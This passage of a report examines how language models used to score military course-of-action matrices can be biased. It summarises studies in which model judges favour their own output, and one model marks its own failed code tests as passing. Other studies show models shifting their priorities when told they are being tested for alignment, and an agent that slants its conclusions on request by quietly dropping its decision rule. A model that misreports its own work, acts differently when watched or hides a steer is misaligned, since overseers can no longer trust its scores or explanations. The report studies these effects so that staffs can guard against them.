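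Janser describes a version of this on the investment committees of major mutual funds. The chair keeps quiet until the members have formulated the options, and the members then vote by secret ballot. The chair keeps control of the decision but avoids steering the group toward an early answer. Janser's source is a telephone interview with one market psychologist, which is better evidence that some committees work this way than that their decisions improved. Commanders can't stay quite so silent, because the staff needs their guidance before it can plan. But they can state the purpose, the limits and how much of one criterion they would trade for another without revealing that they already favour the northern bridge.

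In a large headquarters, the red team section or the operations research section could do the scoring, holding the commander's original weights and calculating the totals. According to the U.S. Army's 2016 manual, the red team section gives the commander an independent look at alternatives, and the operations research section can check the quality of other sections' analytical tools. A battalion staff has neither section, but could ask an officer from a neighboring unit to do it.

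It might also help to hide which plan came from an AI, since officers who know may trust it too much or mark it down because they dislike the tool. Someone would also have to put every plan into the same format and at about the same length, because an AI draft is likely to be longer and tidier than one the staff wrote. That person would know which plan came from the AI, and in a small headquarters most of the staff may know already.

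A plan's origin is also useful information, because an officer who knows that a language model wrote a draft can check for the faults those drafts tend to have, such as hidden assumptions about terrain. A staff could therefore score the plans blind, reveal their origins, and then look for faults in all of them. If it finds one, such as a soft riverbank, it should correct the score and log the correction with any changes to the weights.

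## What changes when a language model scores the options or adjusts the weights?

A headquarters with no neutral officer to spare could have a language model score the plans. The model has not argued for any of them, and it can fill in a matrix in seconds. But its scores may favor one plan even if nobody asked for that. An officer may also ask it for a matrix that ranks a chosen plan first.

Researchers have closely studied the bias that models show without being asked to, mostly by having them grade medical answers, code and short texts. The evidence on bias that users request comes mainly from studies of statistics and advice. A search found no test of either kind of bias with military plans.

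### When the model that wrote a plan also scores it

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own output above comparable work by others. It could affect any staff that uses the same tool to draft plans and compare them. The Army's experimental COA-GPT is meant to do both.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing American doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them. The answers appeared in shuffled order, without the names of the models that wrote them. To separate favoritism from real quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

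| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answers too high | Average rank of its answers (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 6.99 |

All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The size of this bias was only weakly related to answer quality. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and the Qwen models wrote the worst, but the two GPT models showed the most bias.

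Fixed criteria made almost no difference to the judge's bias in this study. When the researchers removed them for 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26 places.

A language model can favor its own work even when the criteria leave no room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used pass-or-fail criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. On the coding problems, eight of 12 judges were clearly more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so. It judged 97 percent of all the tests correctly, but its mistakes were concentrated in its judgments of its own work.

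A much smaller bias could still decide a close comparison. Suppose a model overlooks 20 percent of the faults in a rival's plan and 30 percent of the faults in its own, a gap within the range that Pombal and colleagues found. If each plan has ten faults, the model finds eight in the rival's and seven in its own, so its own plan looks better although the two are equally flawed.

### Favoritism or a shared mistake

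Some of this apparent favoritism may be incompetence, since a model that gets a hard question wrong may be unable to recognize any wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer. The judges often voted for the replacement too. The researchers attribute an average of about 90 percent of the self-preference measured in earlier work to judges' uncertainty on such questions, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

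They tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so their figure may not apply to the models in the table. Pombal and colleagues also checked whether hard problems explained their coding results, and GPT-5's self-preference remained high in every group except the easiest.

A language model's incompetence could harm a staff's decision as much as favoritism toward its own plan. If the model drafted a river crossing without checking the far bank for mud, it will probably miss the mud again when it scores the plan for risk, and it may miss it in a rival plan too.

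The wording of a plan may also matter. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 ideas for a story from a list of 200, then scored one another's selections on four criteria. The models wrote no text, so none could favor its own style. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

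This suggests that a staff could reduce the bias by having someone rewrite every plan in the same plain format. But choosing story ideas has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a common format would also expose a shared mistake about a riverbank.

Chae and colleagues found a separate effect when they told a judge model whose selection it was scoring. The judge gave scores about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label was "your own selection" than when it was "another language model", whether or not the label was true. An officer could accidentally cause the same effect by asking for scores in the conversation where the model drafted the plan. Opening a new conversation and removing any mention of the author would avoid this.

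Hiding product names seems to help much less. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so most of the bias came from something in the answers.

### Length, order and starting numbers

In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote it. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more complete. But an AI-made plan twice as long as its rivals could gain as much from its length as from being scored by the model that wrote it.

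The order of the options can matter too. When Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers and corrected for their position, the average self-preference didn't change, so order doesn't explain that bias. But it could change the result of a close comparison between two plans. A staff could check for this in a minute with the method Pombal and colleagues used when they had judges compare answers in pairs. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

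Language models also show anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the number. Depending on the model, the figure in the first question clearly moved the answer on 22 to 61 percent of the questions, including some where the figure was irrelevant. The two models that reasoned at length before answering were affected least often, at 22 and 25 percent.

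*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of eight biases, including anchoring, and found biased answers in 18 to 57 percent of cases across 45 models. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but made one worse. Both studies used older models than the medical study did, but they still give a staff reason to ask for a model's weights before showing it the chief of staff's estimates.

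*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) also warns that model-made scores tend to cluster near the middle of the scale, which makes random variation count for more. The two judges that Chae and colleagues set aside were an extreme case: at least 81 percent of their ratings on each criterion fell on two neighboring scores. If every plan gets a 6 or a 7 for risk, a heavy weight on risk may mostly amplify random differences between the scores.

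In the medical study, judges picked the same best answer with and without the criteria 87 percent of the time, but produced the same full ranking only 16 percent of the time. Some of the changes in the best answer may be ordinary variation between runs, like the changed rulings Epstein found when models umpired the same wargame action twice.

### Weights that depend on the wording

A model that gives an overall verdict on a plan also has implicit weights, which are how much each consideration changes its answer. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured these weights in 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high. Chupilkin gave the models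 all 32 combinations ten times to work out how much each factor affected their ratings.

He then repeated everything with one extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, but civilian victims came first for 12 when it was included. This shift came mainly from a lower weight on success, since the average weight on civilian victims hardly changed.

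This simplified task gave the models only the words "low" and "high". A real planning prompt contains many sentences that could have a similar effect, such as a reminder about civilian harm or a line about who will review the answer. If a staff asks only for an overall ranking, nobody can see whether such a sentence has changed the priorities.

The choice of model can also matter. In 90 simulated conflicts described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, but the gap shows that a staff can get a different attitude to risk by switching models.

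Asking the model to state a weight for each criterion makes the weights visible. Several recent systems do this with the analytic hierarchy process. The model compares criteria two at a time, and a formula turns the comparisons into weights, as in the Army's old DECMAT program. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to legal questions, such as which category of trademark the word "Salt" belongs to.

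Model-made comparisons can contradict one another. A model might rate speed above safety, safety above supply, and supply above speed, and as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) explains, no weights can reproduce such a circle. These systems therefore calculate a consistency index:

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of criteria, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons. When the comparisons agree perfectly, λ equals n and the index is zero. The systems usually divide the index by the value expected from random comparisons and accept a result below about 0.1. The system in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) allows 0.15 and automatically repairs comparisons that fail.

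This check can detect inconsistent judgments but not weight tuning, because anyone who starts from a winning set of weights can work backward to comparisons that agree perfectly. In the Army's sample matrix, for example, COA 1 wins with weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 4. An officer could report that mass is four times as important as simplicity and twice as important as maneuver, and fill in the other comparisons the same way. The index would then be zero, which is better than most honest attempts would achieve.

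### Asking for a matrix in which the chosen plan wins

Spreadsheets already made it easy to find weights that favor a chosen plan. A language model also supplies criteria, definitions and written reasons for the numbers, which probably makes the tuning easier to do and harder to spot. This is an inference, as a search found no experiment in which people asked a model for a matrix that favored a chosen plan.

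The parts of such a tool already exist for honest purposes. *CritLens* (2026) describes a system that takes one sentence about choosing a printer for a remote team, generates four to six main criteria, splits each into two to four smaller ones, and produces weights and justifications. The design requires human review, partly because language models acting as judges can favor an option because of where it appears or how long its text is.

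*Doc2AHP* (2026) comes closer to weight tuning. It converts an instruction such as "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost" into a mathematical constraint, then looks for weights that satisfy the constraint and stay close to the judgments of a group of model agents.

A plan's total is a weighted sum, so "COA 1 must win" can be written as the same kind of constraint. The program would then return the least suspicious weights that make COA 1 win. In the Army's sample, no weight would have to change by more than about a fifth of a point. Nothing in *Doc2AHP* suggests that anyone has used the method this way.

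A user can also tilt the result by choosing how to define a criterion. Suppose one river crossing is fast but reaches soft ground, and another is slow but reaches firm ground. If "risk" means losses before the first tanks are across, the fast crossing scores well. If it means losses in the first six hours on the far bank, the slow crossing scores well. Both definitions sound sensible, and a model can write a paragraph in support of either. Recomputing the totals under other weights wouldn't reveal the tilt, because the definition has already changed the scores.

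### Would the model refuse?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human respondents. *Stanford/CMU quantitative findings on LLM sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the later journal version, reports that the models endorsed users' positions 49 percent more often than people did when giving general advice. An officer who tells a model that the northern crossing looks best might therefore get too much agreement, but slanting an analysis to favor that crossing would require more of the model than agreeing does.

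The nearest test of that comes from statistics. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents (Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5) a dataset and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times without human help, from research design to written conclusion. The researchers also tried two kinds of slanted instruction.

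| Instruction | Statistical estimates | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Broadly similar to those of human teams | 10% of Claude Code's runs supported the hypothesis |
| The researcher holds anti-immigration views | No overall shift, though the choice of methods changed | No shift in either agent |
| Look for results that support the hypothesis | Almost unchanged for Claude Code | 90% of Claude Code's runs supported the hypothesis |

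Merely mentioning a preference therefore had less effect than the advice studies might suggest, while an explicit request had a very large effect on one of the two agents. An analyst would normally state a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and statistically significant. Under the slanted instruction, Claude Code reached its new conclusions by leaving out this rule rather than by loosening its standards.

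A matrix could go wrong in the same way. The scores and weights might be sound, while the written summary emphasizes two criteria where the favorite leads and omits the total. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would find nothing wrong. A model's refusal to falsify a score would also be limited reassurance, since its summary could still mislead.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) acknowledges that agents can show caution about p-hacking, but warns that this caution can't guarantee valid results. P-hacking means trying analyses until one looks significant.

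Alizadeh and colleagues used only one research question, and its political topic may have made the agents unusually careful. The researchers did not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and the search for this report found no similar steering test of either model. A newer model might refuse more often or write a more convincing case.

### Reasons that omit the real cause

Asking the model to explain its weights may not reveal a slanted matrix. Chupilkin cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's explanation can omit a cue that affected its answer. If an officer mentions the colonel's preference and the model then raises the weight on speed, its explanation may refer only to the enemy reserve.

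Some systems add to the problem by giving the model the total scores before it writes its reasons. In *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025), a model scores every option on every criterion, and the system adds up the scores. The model then receives the totals and describes each option's strengths and weaknesses. This is much like a staff filling in its matrix after agreeing on a plan. A staff could instead have the model write its reason for each score before anyone calculates a total.

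Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning may not help much either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of whether models cheat on tasks, notes that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash return only summaries of their reasoning. It therefore treats its counts of suspicious reasoning in those two models as minimums.

### Using the model to check the matrix

The same abilities that make a model useful for tuning could help a staff find weak points in its own comparison. No one seems to have tested a complete procedure for this on a staff's matrix, although some of its parts have been tested elsewhere.

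An ordinary program can already compute how the options score under every weighting, and a staff should have the model write and run such a program rather than estimate the answer in prose. The model would contribute by translating the commander's guidance into limits on the weights that the program tries.

Coding agents seem to try many versions of an analysis. In the immigration study, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. The extra estimates help only if the staff sees all of them, since a long list also gives a biased reader more to choose from.

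A staff could ask the model for the best honest matrix in support of each plan, including the losing ones, using the same instructions and facts each time. If the model can make an equally good case for two plans, the commander learns that the matrix doesn't give a reason to prefer either one. The commander may also learn that one plan wins only with an odd definition of risk.

The earlier experiments by Le and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues give some support to showing people evidence on every option, but they didn't test competing matrices. The immigration study suggests that a model can produce a one-sided case on request, but the staff would have to check that each case kept to the facts.

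A spreadsheet's change history can show that someone raised the weight on civil control after seeing the totals. A model could also compare the stated reason for the change with the wargame notes and flag it if it mentions no new fact. Alizadeh and colleagues similarly compared each agent run's written plan with the analyses it carried out. Without that record, they could not have seen that every Claude Code run went beyond its plan.

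A model's instructions strongly affect how well it checks work. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post, reports a related test in which Codex looked for published results that couldn't be reproduced. It caught 90 percent of them under normal instructions and 60 percent when the prompt encouraged it to confirm the results. An officer who asks a model to "confirm that these weights are reasonable" may therefore get a much weaker check than one who asks it to find the least justified change.

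A model's one real advantage over a human checker is that a staff can have it repeat the task with no memory of the first attempt. *Inference after coding agents* proposes using such repetition in statistics. The method replays an agent many times on parts of the data to estimate how much more often the agent selects an analysis when the result looks favorable, then uses that estimate to correct the reported result.

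A staff could borrow the idea by swapping the plans' scores and asking the model for weights again. If the model recommends a heavy weight on mass only when the favored plan scores well on mass, its recommendation depends on something other than the mission. The same test wouldn't work on an officer, who would remember which plan was ahead. The idea is untested for decision matrices.

**Scoring with the author hidden.** This is the best tested of the four uses, and the results are disappointing. The models in the medical study favored their own answers even without seeing any names. Hiding the author still makes sense, given the effect of the words "your own", but using a model that didn't write any of the plans would matter more. That model should also come from a different developer, because judges ranked answers from their own family of models 1.27 places too high.

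Using several judges reduces self-preference further. If eight models judge a plan, and the two from the model family that wrote it rank it 1.27 places too high, the average rank shifts by only about a third of a place. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models and found that a majority vote reduced self-preference without removing it. They also found less bias after dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most. A staff should be careful about copying that step, because disagreement over a plan's risk may be the panel's most useful output.

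### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start without officers by giving current models two plans and a matrix in which the southern crossing narrowly wins, then varying the request. They could ask for a fair comparison, mention that the colonel prefers the northern crossing, or ask for a matrix in which the northern crossing wins. They could run each version a hundred times and count how often a model refused, complied openly, or complied without disclosing that it had worked toward a requested result. They would need to repeat the test with the plans reversed, in case the model favored one of them regardless of the request.

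The main experiment would then use human planners, who would each read the mission and write down weights before seeing any plan. They would then receive two plans with fixed scores and a note that a senior officer favors one of them. The researchers would choose the favorite at random and set the scores so that it narrowly lost under the planner's own weights. A comparison group would get the same materials without the note, to show how often people change their weights for other reasons.

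The planners would work in one of three randomly assigned ways:

| Group | What planners could use |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | A matrix that recalculates the totals |
| Open assistant | The same matrix and a language model with no special instructions |
| Checking assistant | The same matrix and a model that shows every weighting, argues for each plan and logs late changes |

Researchers would mainly measure how far each planner's weights moved toward the favorite after the planner saw the totals. They would also record new or split criteria, changed definitions, the time taken and every request to the model. Because the favorite was chosen at random, any excess of changes favoring that plan would be an effect of the note.

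Halfway through the experiment, some planners should learn a fact that justifies a change, such as that the resupply road is closed until noon. Otherwise, researchers would treat every change as suspect.

Experienced commanders would then review the finished briefings without knowing which tools the planners had used. Half of them would also see the original weights and the log of changes. Each reviewer would judge whether someone had tuned the weights and say how sure they were. Researchers should count false accusations as well as correct ones, because a reviewer who flagged every briefing would catch every case of tuning.

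Scoring the written reasons would take a lot of work, but models could do some of it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* used two models from different vendors to classify answers with a written codebook, without showing them which condition had produced each answer. The study first tried Claude Sonnet 5.5 on other models' reasoning, but had to switch to a different model because the API blocked most of the prompts. A planning study should therefore test its judge models beforehand and have officers classify a sample by hand.

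The experiment would need far more people than the 28 officers at Fort Leavenworth in 1992. Suppose 30 percent of planners with a spreadsheet tuned their weights, and 50 percent did so with an open assistant. Researchers would need about 93 planners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, or roughly 280 across the three groups, plus those who never received the note. A staff college could supply that many students over a year or two, as long as each worked alone.

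The most worrying result would be that planners with an open assistant changed their weights no more often, but reviewers caught fewer of the changes. That would mean the model made tuning more convincing. If reviewers who saw the original weights and the log still caught those changes, commanders would have an easy defense that doesn't depend on trusting the model.
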